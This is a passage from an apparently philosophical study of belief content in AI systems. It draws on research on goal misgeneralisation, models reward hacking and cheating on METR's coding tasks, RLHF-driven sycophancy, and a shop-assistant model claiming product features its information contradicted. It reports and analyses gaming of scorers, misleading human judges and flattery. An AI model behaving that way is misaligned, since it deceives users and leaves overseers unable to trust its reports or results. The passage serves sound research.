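The boat doesn't help us choose between the reward and the learned goal, because hitting targets and earning points always went together. The two can be separated in CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels that all had the coin at the far right, next to a wall, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

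Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in new circumstances but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded exactly that, so their aim and the reward signal assign the same content to the agent's belief. By either standard, running right succeeds only if the coin is at the right-hand end, so the agent believes that the coin is there, and on the new levels this belief is usually false. If the agent has instead learned the goal of getting as far to the right as possible, running right succeeds whenever the way is open, and the agent has no belief about the coin that could be false.

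We can't tell from the reward during training which goal an agent learned. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, describes two agents that started with the same kind of training, on levels where the coin was always at the right. Both received reward only for coins there. The ordinary agent trained on 100,000 such levels and still learned the wrong goal. The other kept learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about reward, and the paper reports that it learned to go for the coin.

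We learn more from what an agent would do on unfamiliar levels. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the original experiment in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere. This agent and one with the original training might act the same on every level with the coin at the end, and differ only in what they would do on other levels. This supports the defenders of success semantics who count all the actions a belief would lead to, not just the few that happen.

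Looking for the goal inside the system would have been misleading in this case. The training method used an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from each situation and so seems the natural place to find out what the agent values. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the end wall, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, it would have stayed at the wall or come back to it, but it ran through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic's estimates help to train the actor, but the actor doesn't use them to choose a move. An account of content based on inner structure first has to say which part of the structure plays the role of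 a goal, and here the researchers needed to watch the behaviour to find out.

The learned-goal standard also allows for error, as a theory of content must. In another of their games, an agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key to earn the most reward. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in a corner of the screen. If its goal was to collect keys, these attempts failed because there was no key there to collect. A success theorist can therefore say that the agent falsely believed there was a key in the corner, which seems right.

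### Trading beliefs against goals

We can explain the CoinRun agent's behaviour by a true belief and an odd goal, or by a false belief and the expected goal. On the second explanation, the agent wanted the coin all along but was wrong about where it was. Perhaps it ran past coins in plain view because it didn't recognise them away from the wall, and ran through the wall because it believed that the coin was always a little further to the right. We can keep attributing the same goal to the agent if we add a new false belief to explain each new piece of behaviour.

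In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding runs in which the red line was on the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Both explanations are natural here. The agent may have wanted yellow things and correctly seen one, or it may have wanted lines and mistaken the gem for a line.

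One might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that simplicity isn't enough. They describe an agent by two things. A reward function R gives the value that the agent places on each action in each situation, so in their paper "reward" means what the agent wants and not a training signal. A planner p turns R into a policy π, and it includes all the agent's beliefs, biases and skill. A pair of planner and reward function fits the behaviour when:

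p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that makes them fit, namely one that produces π whatever R is. The proof is trivial, as they admit. Their main result is about what happens when we prefer simple pairs, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. Three peculiar pairs come out close to the simplest possible:

1. The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π regardless.
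2. The agent values doing exactly what π does in each situation, at 1, and everything else at 0. Its planner picks the action with the highest value.
3. The agent disvalues doing exactly what π does, and its planner always picks the action with the lowest value.

Each of these pairs takes only a few more lines of code than a description of π. No pair that fits can be much simpler than π, since we can work out π from the pair, so simplicity gives us no reason to reject these three. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward function, the changes cancel out and the new pair is almost exactly as simple as the old one. For example, the CoastRunners boat would behave the same way if its reward function penalized points and its planner chose the actions with the lowest reward.

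Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanations people would accept for human behaviour are much more complex than these three, because they contain many judgements about when and how people are irrational. This matters less for a boat in a game, whose behaviour may have a sensible explanation that is also short. But simplicity still doesn't rule out the explanation that the boat hates points.

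Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a serious problem for success semantics because it holds even if we know what the agent would do in every situation, so appealing to dispositions as well as actual behaviour doesn't help. If we put the hatred of points into Whyte's formula, we still get a content for the belief that makes the boat turn back into the lagoon. The belief is true only if circling keeps the score down. It is therefore false on every lap, but nothing in the formula shows that we started from the wrong desire.

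To rule out such explanations, Armstrong and Mindermann say, we need what they call normative assumptions about what agents are likely to want or what counts as being roughly rational. People routinely make them about each other. Interpretationists make one by definition, because they assume that the system is rational. Langosco and colleagues use a similar assumption in their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation. They begin with a prior probability for each possible goal R and revise it in the light of the agent's path τ:

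P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R)

One common choice makes P(τ | R) proportional to e^R(τ), so an agent is more likely to take a path that scores higher under its own reward function R. The researchers used such calculations in a small grid world to estimate the probability that a policy was pursuing any goal at all. They estimated 0.9999 for a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location and about 0.07 for one that got stuck after its starting point changed. But they acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

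Assuming that the agent is rational rules out the boat that hates points, but it doesn't remove the trade-off, as an example in Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix shows. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only one hand could beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have concluded from the cards that he probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the stronger one. The two goals are exact opposites here, but her call is rational under either explanation.

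If we could read the procedure by which Alice decides, we could see whether she uses the cards or Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. This counts in favour of accounts that appeal to inner structure. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that the procedure is informative only if we already know that one of its variables stands for the cards and another for Bob's behaviour, which is the same question about content again. We could also watch Alice when she has seen Bob's hand, but then we are assuming what she believes in order to find out what she wants. Similarly, if we assume that the CoinRun agent recognises a coin in plain view, its running past shows that it doesn't want the coin much.

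Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goals can be measured objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internal states. Suppose a mouse in a maze heads for some cheese. Its goal could be that piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in the cheese, or not being hungry. For any goal we propose, we can add a further condition and ask whether the mouse's goal includes it. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a formal description fits a system.

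This seems too pessimistic about particular comparisons. The permeable wall gave Langosco and colleagues a good reason to prefer "move right" to "move to the wall", and a rough answer can be useful even if it leaves finer distinctions open. But any indeterminacy in the goal carries over to the belief. If we can't tell whether the mouse wants cheese or protein, we can't use its successes to tell whether it believes there is cheese in the corner or believes there is protein there.

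### Coding agents that exploit their scorers

The boat couldn't have known that it was failing its designers, but recent language models can say what people want from them, so it is harder to attribute their behaviour to ignorance. METR tested models from several developers on programming and research tasks and found them "reward hacking", or getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring or set-up instead of solving the problem. Most of its figures concern o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. An early version reward hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs across one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. Overall, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common in the second set, perhaps partly because the model could see the whole scoring function there.

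After o3 had produced one such plan, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. In 10 out of 10 trials it answered no. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes. METR also tried adding instructions to one of the tasks, with 20 runs for each version. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

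| Addition to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to reward hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Avoid shortcuts, because the work will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

Telling the model not to cheat made little difference. The results differ from those on the original task by two or three runs out of 20, which is too few to draw any conclusion from the rise to 95 per cent.

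One explanation is that o3 wanted to do what the user asked but falsely believed that exploiting the scorer was acceptable. Another is that it wanted a high score and had true beliefs about how to get one. The instructions count against the first explanation, because telling o3 what the user would accept should have helped if its problem was a false belief about that. Its "no" answers also count against the first explanation, but where it answered "yes", it may still have had the false belief. METR also suggests that models might treat such tasks as a kind of game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

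But answering a question is also an action, so an action-based account has to interpret o3's "no" answers like any other action, rather than treat them as a direct view of what it believed. Perhaps o3 had one belief about the user's intentions, which it reported when METR asked and disregarded while it worked. Or perhaps the question prompted a judgement that had played no part in the plan. Someone who cheats at cards and admits it afterwards probably knew at the time, but we infer this because we know a good deal about how people's beliefs persist.

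METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, shows how much depends on what counts as success. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as improving one's results by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time.

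METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

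The first figure counts as success roughly what the designer intended, and the second counts whatever the scorer accepts. The model is the same in both cases, but one estimate is more than 20 times the other. These figures estimate what the model can do, not what it believes, but success semantics makes beliefs depend on success too. If a command works only because of a flaw in the scorer, the standard we choose determines whether the belief behind it counts as true or false.

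Defenders of success semantics can reply that Whyte's formula defines success by the agent's own desires, not the designer's, so an agent that cheats poses no special problem. The agent wants a high score and believes that the scorer has a certain flaw, and its action succeeds just when the scorer has that flaw. When the action succeeds, the belief is true, even if the user is unhappy with the result. This description also helps explain why o3 exploited the scoring more often when it could see how the scoring worked.

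The reply is right about the designer's aim, and it can account for the agents' mistakes as well as their successes. On one kind of task, METR's agents often assumed they had access to the answers to a set of programming problems and wrote code to read them, although there were none to read. METR was unsure whether to call this cheating, but it is a good example of a false belief, because the attempt failed even if success only means getting a high score.

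But the reply depends on saying correctly what the agents want. The goal must be something like a high score or a passed check, which the model learned to pursue in training and carried over to METR's tasks. It can't be reward in the strict sense because, as METR notes, models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. If o3 wanted reward, all its exploits in these tests failed, and its beliefs about the scorer would count as false even when it had understood the scorer perfectly. We infer the goal from the model's behaviour and from assumptions about what it knows. The model may also have no single standing goal. Suppose it reward hacks in under 1 per cent of runs on one set of tasks and in every run of another task. It may find honest work easier in the first set, but it may also have goals that change with the prompt, as Goldstein and Levinstein suspected of agents like these.

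A more promising approach is to change an agent's beliefs and see which changes affect what it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on o3. As Rogero describes it, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research trained the model further on assumptions about what users and developers prefer and about what the grading algorithm prefers, then looked at what it did when the two conflicted. It strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as its training progressed. Learning that the grader prefers something else should make little difference to an agent that wants to please the user, so this is better evidence about goals than another example of cheating would be.

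The method still relies on knowing what the extra training taught the model. If training it on the statement that the grader prefers short answers instead made it believe that users prefer them, the results would mean something else. Someone who uses actions as evidence of goals can reasonably accept that risk. It is more awkward for someone who holds that actions give beliefs their content, because researchers must know the contents of the new beliefs before they can use the actions to identify the goal.

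### Whether reward is what an agent aims at

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the view that a reinforcement learning agent aims at reward by definition, which would leave less to discover about its goals. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens the computations that were active in the network at the time, which probably concerned rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because training never strengthened a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed.

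Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. The usual argument that training will produce such agents is that training selects the agents that get the most reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain place, and the only red object is there, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for reaching that place.

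This is also a problem for accounts of content that appeal to causal history. Teleosemantics would identify what the CoinRun agent represents by what training selected its inner states for. During training, getting the coin, getting the reward and getting to the right-hand end all happened together, so the history of selection doesn't favour one of them over the others. Whyte's condition about reinforcement has the same problem, since all three came before the change that made the action more likely.

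Turner restricts the essay's argument to a family of training methods in which the agent doesn't plan using an explicit model of its environment, and says that he hadn't yet analysed systems that begin as language models. This gap matters because language models read about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins. If such a model already reasons about how to satisfy a grader, training can strengthen that reasoning just as it strengthened the robot's dealings with rubbish. So it is more plausible that a coding agent aims at its grader's verdict than that the boat aimed at its points. But an agent could care about the verdict without caring about the number that adjusts its weights.

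People don't always aim at what gets them paid either. METR offered people money for the best possible scores on its tasks, and knows of only one who exploited the scoring the way the models did. It adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

A different proposal comes from the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*. He notes that in standard reinforcement learning, reward has two roles, which we can see in a common rule for learning the value V of a situation s, meaning the reward that the agent can expect from it:

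δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

V_new(s) = V_old(s) + δ

Here r is the reward and s′ is the next situation. A mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, with r = 1. If it expected nothing before or after, then δ = 1, and the sound now has a value of 1. The mouse uses r to update its estimate, and r is also what it is estimating. De Font-Reaulx thinks that in people and other animals, different things play these two roles. On his view, a reward signal is only evidence of some underlying value, much as light on the retina is evidence of an object's distance, and the agent aims at the value.

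The two views disagree about an agent that takes control of its own reward signal and turns it up. If success consists in getting reward, the agent has succeeded, and its belief that turning up the signal would get it what it wants is true. That belief is false if reward is only evidence of success, and the agent has deceived itself, like someone who adjusts the bathroom scales to lose weight. De Font-Reaulx counts it as a strength of his account that a rational agent for which reward is only evidence would have no reason to tamper with the signal.

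This may be the better account of people, but it doesn't show that the boat was aiming at victory and treating its points as evidence. The researchers treated points that way, but for the boat to have done so, something in its network would have had to estimate how well the race was going, using points as one source of information. De Font-Reaulx allows that an agent can't learn the right values from a systematically misleading signal, such as one that responds to sugar when the agent aims at healthy eating. Points in CoastRunners were misleading in the same way.

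Both views also cause trouble for success semantics because they give an agent only one ultimate desire, whether all its actions aim at reward or, as de Font-Reaulx believes, at one underlying value. Success theorists separated Nora's belief about the beer from her other beliefs by comparing actions with different aims, and with a single ultimate desire there is much less to compare. We can still vary the agent's other beliefs and its intermediate aims, but each belief ultimately becomes a belief that some action will satisfy that desire.

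A coding agent's goals appear more varied. The same state, prompted by the same log file, might lead the agent to merge a change for one user, write a summary for another and look for a flaw in the scorer during a test. If we knew what the agent was trying to do in each case, its successes might show that the state is about the tests and not about the log. But we can infer only the user's goal from its instructions, and o3's behaviour when told not to cheat shows that an agent's own goal can be very different.

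## A chatbot trained on human approval

The coding agents exploited flaws in the programs that scored them. In RLHF the scorer is a person, or a model that imitates people's ratings. People can only rate a reply by what they believe about it, so a false reply can score higher than a true one when the rater is mistaken. An account that defines content by success therefore has to cover a system that keeps succeeding by saying false things.

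### Crates and stickers

In an invented example, a system inspects crates and labels each one "safe" or "unsafe". Of the crates, 70 per cent are safe. A human rater gives the system a reward of 1 if she agrees with the label and 0 if she doesn't. She can't see inside the crates, so she calls a crate safe exactly when it has a green sticker. Green stickers appear on 90 per cent of the safe crates and 40 per cent of the unsafe ones. The system can see the stickers too. It also has an internal detector, a pattern in its activations that correctly indicates, for 95 per cent of crates, whether the crate is safe. The detector's errors are independent of the stickers.

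If the system labels crates by their stickers, it always agrees with the rater and earns an average reward of 1.0. Out of 1,000 crates, 750 have a green sticker, of which 630 are safe and 120 are unsafe. The system labels all 750 "safe", so 84 per cent of its "safe" labels are true.

If the system labels crates by its detector, it agrees with the rater when they are both right about a crate or both wrong:

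safe crates: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

unsafe crates: 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.59

average reward: 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.59 = 0.779

About 98 per cent of its "safe" labels are now true, but it earns less. Training that increases reward will therefore favour the stickers.

One of the trained system's states makes it label a crate "safe". If success means reward, the label succeeds exactly when the rater will call the crate safe, so by Whyte's formula this state is the belief that the rater will approve. That seems a fair description of what the system believes. The formula doesn't make the state a belief that the sticker is green, because Whyte wants the least demanding condition that guarantees success, and a green sticker guarantees it only as long as the rater keeps to her rule.

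The formula does worse with the detector. In the trained system, the detector never affects a label, so it causes no action whose success could give it a content, even though it is the system's most accurate indicator of safety. In another system that does label crates by its detector, labels also earn reward only when the rater agrees, so the formula again assigns the content "the rater will approve". The detector's "safe" reading is true 89 per cent of the time as a belief about the rater, but 98 per cent of the time as a belief about the crate, so the formula assigns it the less accurate of the two contents.

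How much approval the chatbot loses by telling the truth depends on how often the rater is wrong. Suppose green stickers appear on 95 per cent of safe crates and 5 per cent of unsafe ones.

| | Stickers on 90% of safe and 40% of unsafe crates | Stickers on 95% of safe and 5% of unsafe crates |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for following the sticker | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average reward for following the detector | 0.779 | 0.905 |
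| "Safe" labels that are true, following the sticker | 84% | 98% |
| "Safe" labels that are true, following the detector | 98% | 98% |

With the better stickers, the system loses less than half as much reward by following the detector as with the worse ones. Some of the remaining loss comes from the detector's mistakes. With a perfect detector, a system that always told the truth would earn 0.81 with the worse stickers and 0.95 with the better ones, losing reward exactly as often as the rater was wrong. The formula still assigns the content "the rater will approve" when the stickers are better, although this now differs from "the crate is safe" on only one crate in twenty.

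### How training on approval changes what models say

AI researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to affirm what the user seems to believe even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it worse. They study an idealised form of RLHF that starts with a base model and multiplies the probability of each reply y by a factor that grows with its reward r(y):

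P_new(y) ∝ P_base(y) × e^(β·r(y))

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high reward. They prove that training makes the model agree with a false belief more often exactly when the average value of e^(β·r) is higher for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. If β is small, this means that agreeing replies have a higher average reward.

For an unsafe crate with a green sticker, the label "safe" gets a reward of 1 and the label "unsafe" gets 0. With β = 2, training multiplies the odds of the false label by e², or about 7.4. A model that gave the false label half the time before training gives it 88 per cent of the time afterwards, and one that gave it 1 per cent of the time gives it 7 per cent of the time. This fits another of the paper's results, that training has little effect where the base model is already confident of the truth.

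Developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of replies. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the standard model of such choices fits the raters, the reward model will score agreeing replies higher on average when the average log-odds of a rater choosing the agreeing reply are positive. Raters can therefore prefer the agreeing reply in most pairs while the reward model scores it lower on average. Suppose they prefer it by 60 to 40 in eight pairs out of ten, but reject it by 95 to 5 in the other two. The average log-odds are then about 0.8 × 0.41 − 0.2 × 2.94 = −0.26, so the reward model scores correction higher. Raters might prefer agreement because it seems more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If they often share it, sycophancy should be worst when people rate the answers to their own questions, but this is still a conjecture.

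They also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong opinion or challenge. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement had the higher average reward, and reduced it on the others. Training similarly pushes the system that labels crates towards false labels on the crates the rater gets wrong (19 per cent with the worse stickers and 5 per cent with the better ones) and towards true labels on the rest.

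The best-known experiment with human judges is older and more doubtful. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things a reward might measure: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and how a cheap automatic substitute for that person scores it. RLHF usually trains on the substitute's scores. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. Both groups earned a bonus for correct judgements.

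After RLHF, people's approval rate rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points for the answers about stories, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points for the programs. Correctness barely improved. People also accepted more wrong outputs on items that the model got wrong both before and after training. For the stories, acceptance of these outputs rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with the other. For the programs, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. The programming model had been rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, some of its faulty programs passed every test that the students wrote, and its code was harder to read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

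In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the training set-up had cut the stories so short that, by a language model's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. The original researchers say this limited information was part of the design. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and they found no reward hacking. When they withheld the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but the reward hacking didn't return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human judgements.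 They accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

The model that answered questions about stories seldom had the text it needed to find the right answer, so it could hardly have known the right answer and argued for the wrong one. The experiment may still show that an answer can win approval without being true, but it doesn't give us an example of a system that believes one thing and says another.

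### A shop assistant that had the facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) controlled what a model knew. The title borrows the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard to its truth. In each of 3,600 scenarios, the model plays a shop assistant serving a customer who wants a product with a certain feature. The model's information shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that the product lacks it, or leaves this open. The results below are for a small model before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction.

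| What the model's information shows | Claims that the product has the feature, before RLHF | Claims that the product has the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |

A measure of association between the facts and the model's claims, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. To find out whether the model's beliefs had changed as well, the researchers asked it about the feature in a multiple-choice question and treated the probability it gave to the answer as its belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

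BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and whether it asserts the statement. The index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, and not so much confused about what the truth was.

This interpretation is natural, but a multiple-choice answer is also an action, as were o3's answers to METR. We can treat the answer, rather than the sales pitch, as expressing the belief only if we assume that the model was trying to answer correctly when it chose the answer and to please the customer when it gave the pitch.

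The index also measures only whether beliefs and claims are correlated, which they can be even when neither affects the other. Suppose we count the detector's reading as the belief of the system that follows the stickers. The system would give the same labels even if the detector were broken. Because the stickers and the detector are both related to safety, the index is 0.53 with the worse stickers and 0.22 with the better ones. The lower figure would suggest a fairly sincere system, although its "belief" has no effect on what it says.

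### Sycophancy in released models

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran in ChatGPT, and withdrew it days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In the company's early assessment, this signal, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

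OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and the company went by the users' reaction. So users' approval helped both to train the model and to persuade the company that training had gone well.

The crates show how a change in the mix of rewards can have this effect. Suppose a true label gets a reward of w, a label the rater agrees with gets 1 − w, and a label can get both. With the worse stickers, following the detector brings more reward than following the sticker only if w is above about 0.61. If a developer makes a modest change, lowering w from 0.65 to 0.55, a system that uses only one of the two will then get more reward by following the stickers. If success means reward, the content also becomes awkward to state. The label fully succeeds only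 if the crate is safe and the rater thinks so, and it partly succeeds if just one of these is true.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum, quotes an earlier statement in which the company called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". A disingenuous speaker knows that what they are saying is untrue, but neither statement gives evidence that the model knew this.

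Sycophancy has not declined steadily since then. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares three generations of Google's Gemini models and finds mean sycophancy scores of 1.43 for 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. The rise in 2.5 was statistically reliable but small, and the difference between 2.0 and 3.0 was not significant. Other researchers have changed how they measure sycophancy. *SPINE* (2026) measures it when the user keeps up pressure over many turns. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) covers eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and pairs each conversation with a control that differs only in the user's line.

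Matched controls of this kind test whether a reply depends on the user's words when the facts stay the same, but they can't by themselves show why it does. A model might defer to users because its goal is to please them or because it treats their opinions as evidence.

### Reporting what one knows and reporting what people would think

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center published a report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to tell us what it knows about matters we can't check. They contrast two ways a trained system might answer questions. A direct translator reports what the system itself takes to be true. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the evidence people can see. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in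 front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there.

Suppose we train both on crates whose stickers are all correct, and give the direct translator a perfect detector. Both earn a reward of 1.0. Their answers differ only when somebody puts green stickers on unsafe crates. A few wrongly marked crates in the training set would make things worse, because the direct translator would lose reward for being right and the human simulator wouldn't.

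If success means reward, then under success semantics the state behind either system's "safe" label has the content "the rater will approve". When a crate has a forged sticker and the direct translator labels it "unsafe", the rater disagrees, so success semantics implies that an honest and correct report came from a false belief. Dispositions can still distinguish the two systems, since they would treat forged stickers differently, much as the two CoinRun agents would behave differently if the coin were moved. But this shows only that the systems differ, and we can't say that one of them is reporting what it knows without an account of what it knows.

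Even a direct translator may give a wrong answer if the AI it reports on got its opinions from people. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes a hypothetical chatbot trained on church texts in 1543. A clergyman asks it whether Copernicus is right that the earth goes round the sun. The chatbot might think Copernicus is probably right but deny it to avoid angering the clergyman. It might deny it sincerely, because the Pope does. Or it might weigh the astronomical observations. The chatbot gives the same answer in the first two cases, but it hides its belief only in the first. In the second, a direct translator would faithfully report the Pope's opinion.

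The essay adds that flattery may affect a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. When a user supported a false answer that was easier to justify, models were less likely to mention considerations on the other side, even in the reasoning they wrote before answering. They might have had those considerations in mind without writing them down, which the essay doesn't rule out. If they didn't, the user's opinion had influenced what they concluded and not only what they said. (Some people go further and hold that fine-tuning shifts the contents of a model's states towards what humans believe.)

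### Counting the agent's own desires as success

The success theorist can reply, as with the coding agents, that the agent's own desires set the standard of success, not its reward or its designer's aim. If the system wants its labels to be true, the label "safe" succeeds when the crate is safe, and the state behind it is a belief about the crate. If it wants approval, the state is a belief about the rater. That also seems right, since we would say much the same about a salesperson who will say anything to please a customer.

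So the reward signal doesn't settle the content of the system's beliefs. As before, we first need to know what the system wants, and this is particularly hard to find out in the case of approval. Take a system that cares only about the truth but has no detector. A crate with a green sticker is safe with probability 0.84, and a crate without one is safe with probability 0.28, so the system labels the first "safe" and the second "unsafe". The flatterer gives every crate the same label as this honest system does, but it bases its labels on beliefs about what the rater will approve, while the honest system bases them on beliefs about whether the crate is safe.

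We can tell them apart if the system has a detector. A crate is safe with probability 0.22 when it has a green sticker but the detector indicates "unsafe", and with probability 0.88 when it has no sticker but the detector indicates "safe". A system that wanted true labels would therefore follow the detector whenever the two disagreed, which is on 22 per cent of the crates. If it follows the sticker, it isn't aiming at the truth. But this holds only if the detector's reading was available to whatever chose the label, so we need to know something about how the system works internally before we can interpret what it does.

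The shop assistant is a better case for this reply. The researchers gave the model the facts about the product, yet it claimed that the product had a feature in 67.9 per cent of the scenarios where those facts showed that it did not. The customer had expressed a wish, not an opinion, so it is hard to see how deference to the customer's judgement could explain these claims.

### Looking at actions outside the approval setting

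Success semantics covers all the actions that a state would cause, and labelling crates may be only one of them. Suppose the same system also drives a forklift, and stacks heavy loads on a crate only when its detector indicates "safe". Its goal is to keep the stack standing, which will happen if the crate is safe. The detector's "safe" state then has the right content, namely that the crate is safe, even though the system still labels crates to please the rater.

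This reply lets the theorist say, without changing Whyte's formula, that a chatbot which flatters people may still have accurate beliefs. A detector that wouldn't affect any action in any circumstances still has no content, but this may be acceptable. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that information in a system isn't the system's belief unless the system uses it. They imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. If the uncle predicts that a share will rise, the forecaster predicts that it will fall. The forecaster's predictions are accurate and come entirely from the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own predictions.

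Jacqueline Harding sets three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property: it must carry information about the property, the system must use it for its task, and it must be able to misrepresent the property. An idle detector carries information, but the system doesn't use it. A researcher could still read it with a probe and learn which crates are safe, but would then be in the same position as the uncle's nephew or niece. So accounts based on inner structure may agree with success semantics that an idle detector is not a belief. The two views disagree about a detector that does produce labels, when the only result of those labels is approval.

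The reply also assumes that one state guides both the forklift and the labels, or would guide the labels if approval weren't at stake. We can't take this for granted. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports very limited transfer between measures of truth-seeking. Training a model to do better on one measure was useless or harmful about half the time when the model was tested on something else. A model may answer quiz questions accurately by relying on something it doesn't use when it talks to a customer.

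### When tracking the truth pays

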